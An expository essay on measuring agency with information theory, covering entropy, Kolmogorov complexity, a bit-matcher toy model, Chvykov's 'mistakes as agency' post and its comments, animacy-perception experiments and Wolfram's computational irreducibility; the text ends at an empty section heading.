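# Measuring agency with information theory: computation, prediction, control and randomness

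## What a measure of agency has to do, and the information theory it uses

In biology, philosophy and computer science, an agent is roughly a system that acts on its surroundings in a way that comes from the system itself. People are the standard example, and most researchers would add animals and perhaps some machines. A measure of agency is a formula for calculating how much of an agent a system is from a description of it, such as its possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Some proposed formulas are based on what the system computes, and others on its use of prediction, its control over what happens next, or how hard its behaviour is to foresee. Most use terms from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

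Everyday definitions of an agent assume what a measure of agency should find. If an agent is something that uses its sensors to choose actions that serve its goals, someone must already have identified the sensors, actions and goals. A robot's designer can do this, but nobody can do it for an arbitrary physical system. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, assumes that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and determine everything that happens, with or without an element of chance. The same laws therefore operate in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not, yet the two volumes plainly differ. A definition of agents has to express that difference using only the laws and the states. Biehl takes agents to be entities that perceive, act and pursue goals, and formally defines entity, perception and action, but leaves the pursuit of goals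 undefined.

A number can record differences in agency that a yes or no would miss. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's old puzzle about a rock rolling down a hill and a thermostat regulating a room. The paper uses a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. A system that lacks any one of these has no agency. The rock seems to fail and a person passes, but the thermostat is hard to classify because it meets all four conditions in some minimal sense. A yes-or-no answer must group it either with the person, which ignores almost everything interesting about people, or with the rock, which ignores its useful response to temperature.

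Living things without brains are also hard to classify as agents or non-agents. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how different disciplines treat a slime mould that finds the shortest route through a maze. Control theorists see a minimal agent made of feedback loops, and developmental biologists see clear goal-directed behaviour. Cognitive scientists would probably say it isn't an agent because it lacks memory and explicit goals, while computer scientists see an optimisation process without a real agent. The disciplines divide in much the same way over bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. Hallgren concludes that calling something an agent means choosing a model that predicts well for some purpose. Whether or not that is right, a yes-or-no answer hides most of what the disciplines disagree about.

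The proposed thresholds for agency also differ widely. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), wind that compresses a gas is as much an agent as a human who pushes a piston, because the agent is the point where a description stops tracing causes. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) requires that a system have internal structure that holds acquired information, and that what it does next correlate with that information. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for deliberation with a model of the world. A graded measure could place wind, cells and people on one scale and let users choose the cut-off, but it would need an argument that the scale tracks agency and not something else that grows with it.

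In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object to judging agency by outward behaviour, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and circumstances can hide a capacity. For example, the best poker player at a table may still lose because of bad cards. A measure therefore has to specify whether it assesses what a system does, what it would do in other circumstances, or how it works inside. It also has to specify the system's boundary because, as Abel and colleagues stress, whether the system counts as an agent can depend on where that boundary is drawn.

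### Entropy, information, capacity and program length

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by logarithms so that amounts of information add. A relay with two positions stores one bit, so two relays, which have four joint positions, store two bits.

The entropy of a variable X is the average number of bits needed to specify its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

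where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. For a yes/no event with probability p the usual shorthand is h(p). A fair coin gives h(0.5) = 1 bit, a certainty gives h(0) = 0, and an event that happens 11% of the time gives h(0.11) ≈ 0.5 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If X is the roll of a fair die and Y is whether the roll is odd or even, someone who knows Y still has three equally likely faces to choose from, so H(X|Y) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

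Mutual information is the difference between entropy and conditional entropy, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). For the die and its parity, that is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) note in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* that mutual information is symmetric, meaning X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. Mutual information alone therefore cannot show which of two variables acts on the other, which is a concern when using it to find actions.

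Channel capacity is the most information that could pass from an input to an output, which may be more than actually does. A channel is a fixed set of probabilities for the output given each input, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. For example, a wire that flips 11% of the bits sent along it has a capacity of 1 − h(0.11) ≈ 0.5 bits per use, which a sender reaches by sending 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is still 0.5 bits if the sender always sends 0, even though no information is then conveyed.

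Kolmogorov complexity describes a single object, whereas all of these quantities describe probabilities. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x and then halts, however long it runs. A program a line or two long can output a million digits that go 010101…, but a million fair coin flips almost never have such a short program. The chance that any program for them is even 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself is less than one in a million. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant. A more serious limitation is that no algorithm computes K for every string, so in practice people use compression software to get an upper bound.

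*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Grünwald and Vitányi, explains the sense in which the expected Kolmogorov complexity of a source's messages equals the source's entropy, apart from the information needed to describe the source. For a single message, the two can differ by any amount. A source with only two possible messages, such as a button that transmits one of two encyclopaedias, has at most one bit of entropy, but each message can be arbitrarily complex, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out. A system's choices can therefore have low entropy even when the behaviours it chooses among are very complex.

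### What makes behaviour unpredictable

Several proposals tie agency to unpredictability, and the word covers three different things.

Randomness in the strict sense, or stochasticity, is the uncertainty about what a system will do that remains when its state and inputs are known exactly. Conditional entropy measures it. Quantum measurement is the clearest candidate in physics. *Unpredictability, information, and chaos* explains that for most uncertain events, an archive somewhere holds a record that would resolve the uncertainty, but no record of a quantum outcome exists before the measurement.

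Uncertainty can also come from missing information. A coin that has already landed under a cup has one bit of entropy for the person across the table and none for the person who peeked. Crutchfield and Feldman list many reasons an observer may lack information. The observer may not know the rules that govern the process, may have a poor instrument, or may have watched for too short a time. Chaotic systems add to the uncertainty by amplifying tiny unknown differences into large ones. When measurement is faulty or insufficient, they write, the process "appears more random than it actually is".

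An observer can also have enough information but too little computing power to do the calculation. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long output. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) contrasts two ways of measuring the randomness in such an output. Its Shannon entropy is that of the seed, 128 bits. But for an observer limited to computing time polynomial in the seed's length, nearly all of the million bits count as random, assuming that secure generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture. The observer is missing 128 bits of information, and the rest of the apparent randomness comes from a lack of computing power.

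The same authors trained language models to predict the state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update by a fixed rule that depends only on neighbouring cells. The models received the full starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned to predict perfectly under Rule 15 and improved slowly under Rule 54. They made no progress under Rule 30, even though the starting row fully determines the outcome.

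Entropy measures randomness or missing information, or both, depending on what one conditions on, but it does not measure a lack of computing power. This matters for a conflict that *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) points out between defining agency by unpredictability and defining it by optimisation. An ideal optimiser always takes the best action, so it seems to have no freedom left and should be a poor agent under the unpredictability definition. But only an observer who can work out the best action could foresee it. A weak chess player who knows exactly what a grandmaster wants still cannot predict the grandmaster's next move.

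### The bit-matcher

A very small system, the bit-matcher, is enough to compare measures. In each round, the world supplies a fair random bit W. The matcher produces an action A, which equals W except with probability e. The action then produces an outcome O, which equals A except with probability d = 0.05, because actuators sometimes make errors. Errors in different rounds are independent.

Given the world bit, the only uncertainty about the action is whether an error occurs, so H(A|W) = h(e). On its own, the action is a fair bit for any e, so H(A) = 1. The action therefore carries I(W;A) = 1 − h(e) bits of information about the world.

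| Error rate e | Randomness of the action given the world, h(e) | Information the action carries about the world, 1 − h(e) | Rounds in which the outcome matches the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 95% |
| 0.11 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | about 85% |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

The two middle columns always add up to one bit, so in this system more randomness means equally less responsiveness. The coin-flipper in the bottom row scores highest on a measure that counts only randomness, and the perfect copier in the top row scores highest on one that counts only responsiveness. If agency lies at an intermediate amount of randomness, as has been suggested, a case between these two would have the most agency.

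An observer who sees only the actions, not the world bits, would see fair coin flips in every row of the table and could not tell the copier from the coin-flipper. The Kolmogorov complexity of the actions alone does not distinguish them either, because a record of a thousand actions has a complexity of about 1,000 bits at any of these error rates. If the program also receives the record of world bits, the complexity is roughly 0, 500 and 1,000 bits for the three error rates.

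When e = 1, the matcher is always wrong, but the randomness is again zero and the information is again one bit. These quantities therefore can't distinguish a system that always matches from one that never does. Anyone who thinks that agency involves a goal will need something more to separate the two systems.

If the errors instead come from a pseudorandom generator inside the matcher, the behaviour looks the same to any observer with ordinary computing power. But the generator's seed is part of the matcher's state, so someone who knows the state can compute every error in advance, and the stochasticity drops from h(e) to zero. So h(e) can measure either randomness in the matcher or only an observer's ignorance, depending on what produces the errors.

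The step from action to outcome is itself a channel, with a capacity of 1 − h(0.05) ≈ 0.71 bits. This capacity does not depend on e, so the coin-flipper could influence its outcome as much as the copier could.

The table also doesn't depend on how the matcher works inside. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) studied small artificial agents that evolved separately in simulation to solve the same navigation task, with quite different internal wiring. The mutual information between sensors and motors, the counterpart of the matcher's 1 − h(e), must be identical for any two agents with identical input–output behaviour, so it can't reflect differences in their wiring, even if those differences matter to agency.

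### Four test cases

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is below a set temperature and off otherwise. If the room is too cold half the time, the heater's state carries one bit about the room, and the thermostat is in effect a bit-matcher with e = 0. It seems reasonable for a measure to rank a working thermostat above one whose output is stuck, and both far below a person. People disagree about whether the working thermostat should score above zero. Kagan and colleagues think most people would not want to call it a true agent, and their own scheme requires rules of response that change with the system's activity, which an ordinary thermostat lacks. They list "on/off" thermostats as memoryless and "bang-bang" thermostats one class higher, although engineers use both names for much the same device. The difference may be one bit of memory, which a thermostat needs if it switches on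 at 19° and off at 21°. *Discovering Agents* (2022) tests whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. An installed thermostat fails because it would behave the same way, but the thermostat together with its designers passes because they would have built it differently.

The second system is a fair coin that drives a motor, turning the wheels left on heads and right on tails. Its behaviour has one bit of entropy per toss, the maximum for two outcomes, and carries no information about the surroundings. In both respects it is like the bit-matcher at e = 0.5. Most people would want a measure of agency to give it a score at or near zero. But nothing outside the coin dictates which way the wheels turn, and accounts of agency often require this kind of independence. Someone who thinks of agency mainly as independence from the environment has to explain why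 the coin's independence is not enough.

When only a few pieces are left on the board, a chess program can look up its move in a table, because programmers have already worked out the best move for every such position. The program plays perfectly and without randomness, but it computes almost nothing during play. A program that searched for the same moves would behave identically while doing far more computation. An opponent would lose to both in the same way, and so might naturally give them the same agency score. Someone who thinks that agency lies in the process behind a choice would instead attribute any agency to the calculation that filled the table. The table alone also fails the test in *Discovering Agents*, because its entries would stay the same if the rules of chess changed. A measure may score the two programs the same or differently, but its defenders should be able to say which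 it does and why.

In Rule 110, another cellular automaton, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right holds a 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours hold 1s (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). The row 0001000 turns into 0011000, then 0111000, then 1101000. With a suitable starting row, the automaton can emulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and so can carry out any computation. The emulation's running time grows only polynomially with that of the original machine. Yet Rule 110 has no randomness and very little Kolmogorov complexity. Specifying the row that a single 1 produces after a million steps takes only the rule, the starting row and about 20 bits for the number of steps.

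Measures based on computation are likely to rate Rule 110 highly, and measures based on entropy will give it a score of zero. The intuitive verdict is unclear. An automaton that fills its universe has no surroundings to sense or act on, which suggests a score of zero, or no score. But because Rule 110 can run any program, it can also simulate a world with a creature in it. The same rule then governs the cells that make up the creature and its food, so Biehl's problem arises again. A good measure should pick out the creature, which a high score for the whole automaton would not do.

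## The suggestion that agents are things that make mistakes

The suggestion that agency lies at an intermediate amount of randomness comes from a post on the forum LessWrong about a moving dot, and from the comments below it. In the post, *Mistakes as agency*, Pavel Chvykov (2022) describes unpublished simulations from a year he spent in a cognitive science group at MIT. The group studied why people see some moving things as alive or agent-like and others as mere objects. It showed young children simple shapes that behaved in different ways and checked which ones the children treated as agents. Chvykov tried to find a simple theory that would predict the results.

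The initial idea was that people tell agents from objects by whether their motion seems to involve planning ahead. People who watch something move try to work out what is causing the motion. The thing should look like an agent if its motion makes sense only as part of a longer plan, and like an object if a planner that looks only a moment ahead would produce the same motion, as with a ball rolling down a hill.

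### A point that rolls, plans and errs

Chvykov tried this on a point that moves along a line. Each position on the line has a utility, a number for how good it is to be there. One position is the best anywhere (the global optimum), and another is only the best in its neighbourhood (a local optimum). A graph of utility with high values at the bottom has two valleys with a hump between them. A program repeatedly searches for the motion that would collect the most utility over a fixed period, the planning horizon, with as little acceleration as possible.

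The hypothesis holds only if a planner with a very short horizon moves like an ordinary object. Chvykov reports that such a planner follows Newton's equations, and that lengthening its horizon a little adds a term that looks like damping. Chvykov gives no derivation, so the following sketch is a reconstruction.

Suppose the point is at x with velocity v, and the planner picks one constant acceleration a for the whole horizon T. It maximises utility minus a penalty for accelerating:

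∫₀ᵀ [U(x + vs + as²/2) − (c/2)a²] ds,

where U is the utility and c sets the size of the penalty. Over a short horizon the point stays close to x, so the slope of the utility, U′, hardly changes. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a ≈ (T²/6c) · U′(x).

The acceleration is proportional to the slope. This is Newton's second law for a ball of mass 6c/T² whose potential energy is −U. (The mass stays fixed as the horizon shrinks if c shrinks with T².) Keeping the next term in T gives

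a ≈ (T²/6c) · [U′(x) + (3T/4) · v · U″(x)],

where U″ is the curvature of the utility. In effect, the planner responds to the slope slightly ahead of the point instead of the slope underneath it. Near an optimum the curvature is negative, so the extra term opposes the velocity, as friction does. For example, if U = −x²/2, T²/6c = 1 and T = 0.2, then a = −x − 0.15v. That is the equation of a damped spring, whose swings halve in size about every one and a half oscillations. On top of the hump the curvature is positive and the same term pushes the point along, so the likeness to friction holds only in the valleys.

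Chvykov's first video shows this short-horizon planner, and the point looks like a rolling ball. In the second video, the point starts near the local optimum, and the horizon is long enough for a plan to cross the hump. The point climbs over the hump and settles smoothly at the global optimum. According to the hypothesis, this should have looked like an agent, but to Chvykov it hardly did.

The third video shows two examples of an accident. The program searched for plans numerically, and such a search can stop at a plan that beats all similar plans but isn't the best one. Staying in the nearer valley is one such plan, because going a little way up the hump and back takes effort and gains nothing. This failure never happened with the short planner, which had only the next step to choose, but it was common with the long planner, especially near places where the point could go either way. The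 point would then take a few steps in the wrong direction, and Chvykov noticed that it looked much more alive precisely when it did this.

This led Chvykov to hypothesize that people may see something as an agent mainly because it can make mistakes. The post adds several examples from the arts. Animators give their characters unnecessary movements and make every step different. Singers often record a part twice, once for each stereo channel, because the slight differences make the sound "more alive". A commenter, Algon, objected that these examples are more about what seems natural or human than about what seems to be an agent. This seems right, at least for the music, because a singer is no less of an agent if the engineer copies a single take to both channels.

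The evidence from the videos is thin because it consists of one person's impression of three animations, and that person knew which of them contained errors. It still deserves some weight because the result went against the hypothesis Chvykov was trying to support.

### Whether the intermediate quantity is computation or randomness

Algon asked whether perfect play in a chess endgame, worked out beforehand, would also count as "too perfect". If so, it might seem mechanical because the thinking happened earlier and out of sight. Algon went on to a more general proposal. When people can hold all of a system's behaviour in their heads, a description of its goals and beliefs is about as long as a description of the behaviour, so they gain nothing by calling it an agent. When the behaviour is too complex, even a description in terms of goals is more than they can handle. As premises and a conclusion,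 the argument is:

1. People see a system as an agent when describing its goals and beliefs helps them predict it.
2. If they can simulate the system in their heads, such a description doesn't help.
3. If the system is too complex, they can't find or use such a description.
4. Therefore a system looks most like an agent when its complexity is intermediate.

Chvykov liked the idea of a sweet spot but disagreed about what has to be intermediate:

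1. The algorithm that moves the point is simple enough to understand fully.
2. The point nevertheless looks like an agent when it errs.
3. The algorithm is stochastic, so even someone who understands it can't fully predict the point.
4. Therefore what has to be intermediate is perhaps the amount of stochasticity and not the amount of computation.

Both arguments are about what observers see. Algon pointed out that we can intuitively see an agent where, on reflection, we wouldn't agree there is one, much as a smiley face looks like a person but isn't one. To get a measure of agency from either argument, we would need a reason to think that looking like an agent correlates with being one. Measures that score a system by how well a goal explains its behaviour formalise Algon's view, replacing the human observer with a fixed set of competing models.

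Chvykov's argument has a gap at its first premise. Algon's condition was that people can simulate the system in their heads, which takes more than understanding its algorithm. Rule 30, the cellular automaton that Finzi and colleagues' language models failed to predict, has a rule that is easy to learn, but nobody can picture the row 48 steps later. Similarly, someone can know exactly how a numerical search over long plans works and still be unable to predict, while watching, which valley the point will end up in. So the point may look like an agent because its computation is too long to follow, as Algon would expect.

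It is also unclear whether randomness caused the mistakes. A search that improves a plan step by step can get stuck in a local optimum without any randomness, and if it always starts from the same first guess, it will make the same mistake every time. Suppose instead that the first guess is random, that a single search finds the best plan 70% of the time, and that the program runs several searches and keeps the best result. The point then errs 30% of the time with one search, 9% with two and about 3% with three. The entropy of whether it errs falls from 0.88 bits to 0.44 and then 0.18, so the extra computing removes most of the randomness. If the point then looked less alive, nobody could tell from the videos whether the cause was less randomness or more computing.

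The viewer of a video also can't be responding to stochasticity itself, since a recording shows the same wrong steps every time, and someone who has seen it once can predict them all. A new viewer responds to steps that they can't predict, which true randomness, a pseudorandom generator and an unfinished search can all produce. To test whether the source of the errors matters, an experimenter could compare the stuck search with a perfect planner that receives random pushes, matching the two for how often and how far the point goes astray. If viewers rated the two alike, the source would not matter to how the point looks.

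Mistakes also differ from randomness because a mistake is a failure to achieve some goal, and entropy is defined without reference to goals. Entropy is therefore the same for a bit-matcher that is always right and one that is always wrong. The post's hypothesis is about mistakes and the later comment's is about stochasticity, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Finally, the videos show at most that some error looks more agent-like than none. They include no point that moves mostly at random, so they can't show that the impression fades when there is too much randomness. That part of the suggestion rests on cases like the motor driven by coin tosses, which few people would call an agent.

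Algon didn't accept the change from computation to stochasticity, and still expected people who could easily run the algorithm in their heads to find it less agent-like. But Algon thought randomness might matter because many agents seek power, which involves keeping options open and makes other people less certain what they will do. If so, the uncertainty would be a side effect of having options, so adding noise to a system with no options would not make it more of an agent.

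### Surprise and hidden causes

Another commenter on Chvykov's post, Shmi, agreed that unexpected mistakes make something feel more like an agent. Shmi had argued more broadly in an earlier post that agency is often a product of an observer's inability to explain and predict. When a computer misbehaves, its users often feel that a hostile mind is opposing them, while the programmer who wrote the code sees a bug. Characters in a computer game seem less like agents the better a player can predict them. On this view, a being that could predict people perfectly would see them as automata.

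According to Shmi, something gives the impression of having a mind when an observer cannot make any useful prediction about it, even of the odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Shmi's example is a tornado that keeps turning towards someone who is trying to escape from it. Shmi did not mean that randomness makes something an agent. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can correctly predict even odds, and no run of results counts strongly against that prediction.

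Information theory can express part of this distinction. If outcomes have probabilities p(x) and an observer expects probabilities q(x), the observer's average surprise is

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x).

This equals the entropy of the outcomes plus an excess that is zero only if the observer has the probabilities right. Take the bit-matcher with e = 0.11. An observer who knows the error rate has an average surprise of 0.5 bits per round, all of it entropy. One who expects the matcher to be right 99% of the time has an average surprise of about 0.74 bits, of which 0.24 bits are excess. Shmi's claim connects agency with something like the excess, and Chvykov's connects it with the entropy. The excess depends on the observer, and it disappears as the observer learns the error rate, even though the matcher hasn't changed. (Knightian uncertainty is more extreme, because the observer has no q at all.)

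Several people who replied to Shmi thought this was a fact about observers, not about agency. One had programmed a simulated robot that hunts for food particles and knew exactly how it worked, but was still willing to say it had a limited sort of agency. Another noted that a game player whose moves are easy to predict will seem stupid, but still makes choices. A third suggested that evolution has made people quick to see agents in anything dangerous or surprising, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator. On that view, surprise prompts us to see agents but isn't itself what we are trying to detect. Shmi answered that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency.

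A critic replied that if the tornado really did follow someone through every attempt at escape, that would be evidence that something was steering it. The evidence would be how reliably the tornado reached its target, which is the opposite of unpredictability. Another commenter doubted that surprise alone makes something seem like an agent, because dice and coins don't seem like agents to most people. They guessed that something seems like an agent when predictions about it do clearly better than chance but sometimes fail badly. This is close to Chvykov's third video, in which the point mostly heads for the better valley but occasionally goes the wrong way.

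In a comment on Chvykov's post, tay proposed that mistakes are a special case of changing behaviour for reasons that the observer can't see. tay didn't think the third video showed a mistake, because the moving point at first seems to be pursuing something and then inexplicably "changes its mind", perhaps because it received new information or something happened inside it. Chvykov wasn't convinced that this was more general, because hidden internal forces could guide a particle perfectly through a maze and it would still look like an automaton. This reply counts against the idea that hidden causes are enough to make something look like an agent, but tay emphasised the change in behaviour, and the particle in Chvykov's example shows no such change.

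Psychologists have some evidence that supports tay's suggestion. They usually study animacy, the impression that something is alive, by showing people simple moving shapes. The classic example is a film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which triangles and a circle move around a screen. Viewers describe fights, rescues and love affairs. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this work, notes that the film has none of the usual signs of a mind, such as faces or gazes, and that motion alone is enough to create the impression. The cues include starting to move, speeding up and turning without being touched. Shapes that keep a steady course, or turn because they hit something, don't usually seem alive.

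Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman reduced the display to a single object that changed speed and direction once on an empty background. Both changes made it seem more alive. According to *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, the effect was especially strong if the object also turned to point along its new path. Tremoulet and Feldman later added surroundings, and Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025) report in *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression* that the same changes had little effect when the surroundings suggested an outside cause, such as a collision. The motion was as irregular as before, but viewers could now see an explanation for it. A simple count of randomness would not predict the weaker effect, but tay's account would.

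### Experiments that varied unpredictability

Terada, Fukai and colleagues (2013) ran what is probably the most direct test of how unpredictability affects the impression, in *Effect of Predictability of Behavior on Perception of Animacy and Intentionality*. They filmed a goldfish from above and fitted a statistical model to its swimming, in which the next speed and the next turn depend on earlier ones plus random noise. They then multiplied the variation in speed and the variation in turning separately by 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gave sixteen artificial motions. Seventeen students saw these motions and the real goldfish's path, each shown as a white dot on a black screen at five times normal speed. The students first tried to follow the dot with a pen, and the average distance between pen and dot was used to measure how unpredictable the motion was. They then rated how lifelike and how intentional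 each motion seemed, on scales from 1 to 7.

The harder a dot was to follow, the more alive it seemed (a correlation of 0.79) and the less intentional (−0.58). Variation in turning made a significant difference to the ratings, but variation in speed didn't. Dots that moved in a straight line scored only about 2.3 for seeming alive but scored highest for intention, perhaps because they seemed to be heading somewhere. Dots at each of the three higher levels of turning seemed significantly more alive than those moving straight, but the three levels didn't differ significantly from one another, so the ratings for seeming alive rose and then levelled off without a clear peak.

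*Goal Directedness, Predictability, Intentionality, and Animacy in Animacy Perception* (Takahashi, Ito and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split using another method. Viewers watched a white dot move towards black dots that were either visible or hidden. When the black dots were visible, viewers found the motion more predictable and more intentional, but no more alive. Predictability and animacy were again negatively correlated. Predictability and intentionality were not correlated within either condition, so the visible goal may have raised each separately.

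Chvykov's post treats "agent-like" and "alive" as one impression, but these results suggest they are at least two. The wrong steps in the third video may have made the point look more alive but no more purposeful. If randomness makes a thing look more alive but less purposeful, and people call something an agent only when it looks both alive and purposeful, then a sweet spot could arise at intermediate levels of randomness. Neither experiment asked people for a combined judgement, so this is only a possibility. The intention ratings might also fall at the most predictable extreme because, as Terada and colleagues note, something that only goes back and forth forever doesn't seem intentional either.

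*Interaction with a moving robot influences animacy perception* (Ueda and Fukuda, 2007) did find an intermediate maximum, but only for people who were controlling the robot. The robot, which was 7 centimetres across, had wheels and drove towards light. Ten people each had five minutes to guide it with a torch so that it pushed as many of 30 marbles as possible out of a square. They also watched somebody else do the task. The robot either followed the light exactly or had uniform, Gaussian or 1/f noise added to its course. Uniform and Gaussian noise are ordinary random numbers. In 1/f noise, slow drifts are larger than quick jitters, so each moment resembles the ones before it.

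The people who steered the robot found it more alive and more intentional with 1/f noise than with none, and less alive with the two ordinary kinds of noise. When the same people only watched, the robot scored highest when it followed the light exactly, and its scores fell as its movements became more random. This doesn't fit well with Chvykov's hypothesis, since Chvykov was also only watching. The paper suggests that people who steer the robot have more chance to notice the partial regularity in 1/f noise. Consistent with this, the difference between steering and watching was no longer significant when the task lasted one minute instead of five.

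The maximum is hard to interpret as an intermediate amount of randomness, because the three kinds of noise also differ in how strongly successive moments are related. The experiment therefore varied the structure of the noise as well as the degree of disturbance. Kawabe and colleagues cite a later finding that a robot on a 1/f course looks more alive than one on a Gaussian random course, but that comparison has the same limitation. They also mention that smoothing the course weakens the impression, as does having nearby objects move in step with it.

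People also seem to avoid both regularity and pure randomness when they try to make motion look alive. In one experiment, participants adjusted a simulated double pendulum, which can swing regularly or chaotically, until it looked as alive as possible. Regular swinging and most random motion didn't look alive to them. They preferred irregular motion with some structure, such as small loops at unpredictable moments. In another experiment, ten students moved a dot along a line to make it look random, inanimate or animate. Their inanimate motion was mostly periodic, and their animate motion was neither periodic nor like pure noise. However, the students made the random motion before the inanimate one, which may have encouraged them to make the inanimate motion regular.

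When randomness is varied by degrees, the clearest peak is in how hard a pursuer is to escape, rather than in how it looks. Terada and colleagues describe an experiment by Tao Gao and others in which participants used a mouse to steer a sheep away from a wolf. The experimenters varied how much of the wolf's movement was chasing and how much was random. Participants found it hardest to escape when the wolf chased 60% of the time and moved randomly for the other 40%. They usually escaped from a wolf that always chased. They also escaped from one that never chased, which is unsurprising, since it wasn't after the sheep. The experimenters didn't ask how alive or intentional the wolf seemed, so the result doesn't show whether people see more agency in a mixture of pursuit and surprise.

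Experiments with humanoid robots have compared movements that vary as a person's do with movements that don't vary. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes two studies by Agnieszka Wykowska and others in which participants sat opposite a robot that pointed or looked at things on a screen. Its movements began after either a fixed delay or a delay taken from a person's key presses, and participants judged whether a human was controlling it. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, participants watched the robot iCub behave as if it were playing solitaire while videos ran on a second screen beside it. In one condition its head and eyes replayed the movements of a person who had been distracted by such videos, and in the other they repeated a single pattern.

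Designs like these test only two levels of variability, so they can't reveal a peak. They also don't isolate randomness, because a person's timing carries information about what the person noticed and when. According to the review of embodied agents, variability in human movement is organised in a particular way, and healthy movement is neither too rigid nor too noisy. A robot whose movements vary by the same amount but in a random order might therefore look quite different from one that copies a human.

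Some influences on perceived agency have nothing to do with randomness. Kawabe and colleagues showed people ten-second clips of a small cube-shaped robot with a pair of printed eyes on top. Its wheels turned at smoothly varying random speeds. They generated all the robot's paths with the same settings and varied only the eyes. Separate groups of about 100 people rated how much the robot moved like a living animal, how much it seemed to have intentions and how self-propelled it looked. All three ratings were higher when the eyes were at the front than at the side or the back.

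None of these experiments held the structure of the randomness constant and varied its amount finely enough to show whether perceived agency peaks at an intermediate level. The goldfish experiment comes closest, but it used only four levels of variability in turning. Those levels didn't form a simple scale of unpredictability either, because the dots with the most variable turning stayed within a small area and were easier to follow than those one level below. A better test would keep the noise's structure fixed, increase its strength from zero in many small steps until it dominates the motion, and ask participants separately about life, purpose and agency.

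## Agency as computation that no one can shortcut

Chvykov's moving point may have looked like an agent because viewers could not work out its next steps in time, even if they understood its algorithm. This kind of unpredictability does not require randomness. Several writers, the best known being the physicist Stephen Wolfram, have used it to explain free will or to define autonomy.

### Wolfram's irreducible processes

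In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes nearly as many steps as the process itself. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position on any date without tracing its path. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of bacteria that all divide once per generation. A program that counts them by adding each new bacterium separately needs about a billion additions after 30 generations, but it is reducible, because doubling the total each generation gives the same count in 30 steps. Wolfram thinks that many processes can't be shortened in this way.

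Even people who knew the rule and starting state of an irreducible system perfectly would have to compute every step to find out what it does. In a chaotic system, by contrast, the unpredictability comes from missing information.

Wolfram expects irreducibility almost everywhere because of the Principle of Computational Equivalence, his conjecture that almost all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. A predictor has to work out what a system will do faster than the system does it, and Wolfram argues that it can't do this in general if its computations are no more sophisticated than the system's.

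Wolfram applies this idea to free will. Nerve cells presumably follow definite laws, but he suspects that the brain as a whole performs an irreducible computation, so no one could work out a person's decision more directly than by following the thinking itself. Observers see freedom in behavior they can't readily predict. They treat an animal's simple reflex as automatic, but they might say that a complicated cellular automaton, in Wolfram's words, "just decides to do this or that". This apparent freedom requires neither outside influence nor a source of randomness.

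Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist, accepts computation that no one can shortcut as an explanation of why people believe they are free, but not as a reason to think they are. In a chapter of *Irreducibility and Computational Equivalence* (Zenil, 2013), he imagines Bob, a deterministic Turing machine, and Alice, who knows Bob's rules but has no formula for his state at a distant time. Alice can reasonably believe that Bob is free. Yet each of Bob's states follows from the one before, so nothing seems to be up to him. Similarly, a puppet doesn't have free will just because an audience that doesn't know the choreography can't predict its next pose.

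The puppet's audience lacks information, which is a different problem from irreducibility. But suppose that Rule 30, which looks irreducible, controlled the strings. Even someone who knew the rule and the starting row would then have to compute the performance step by step. The puppet still wouldn't be an agent, because the hard computation would happen outside it. A measure of agency therefore has to consider where a computation happens as well as how hard it is to shortcut.

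Bringsjord's point about Bob is more controversial. Compatibilists, who think a choice can be both determined and free, could answer that the rules are part of Bob, so whatever they produce is up to him.

Wolfram comes closer to a measure of agency in a note on responsibility. He suggests that people hold young children and animals less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated, so what they do is less free of their surroundings and underlying rules. A scale of agency based on sophistication would have only two levels, though, because under his Principle of Computational Equivalence nearly everything that isn't obviously simple is equally sophisticated. Children, adults and Rule 110 would all share the upper level.

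### What irreducibility excludes

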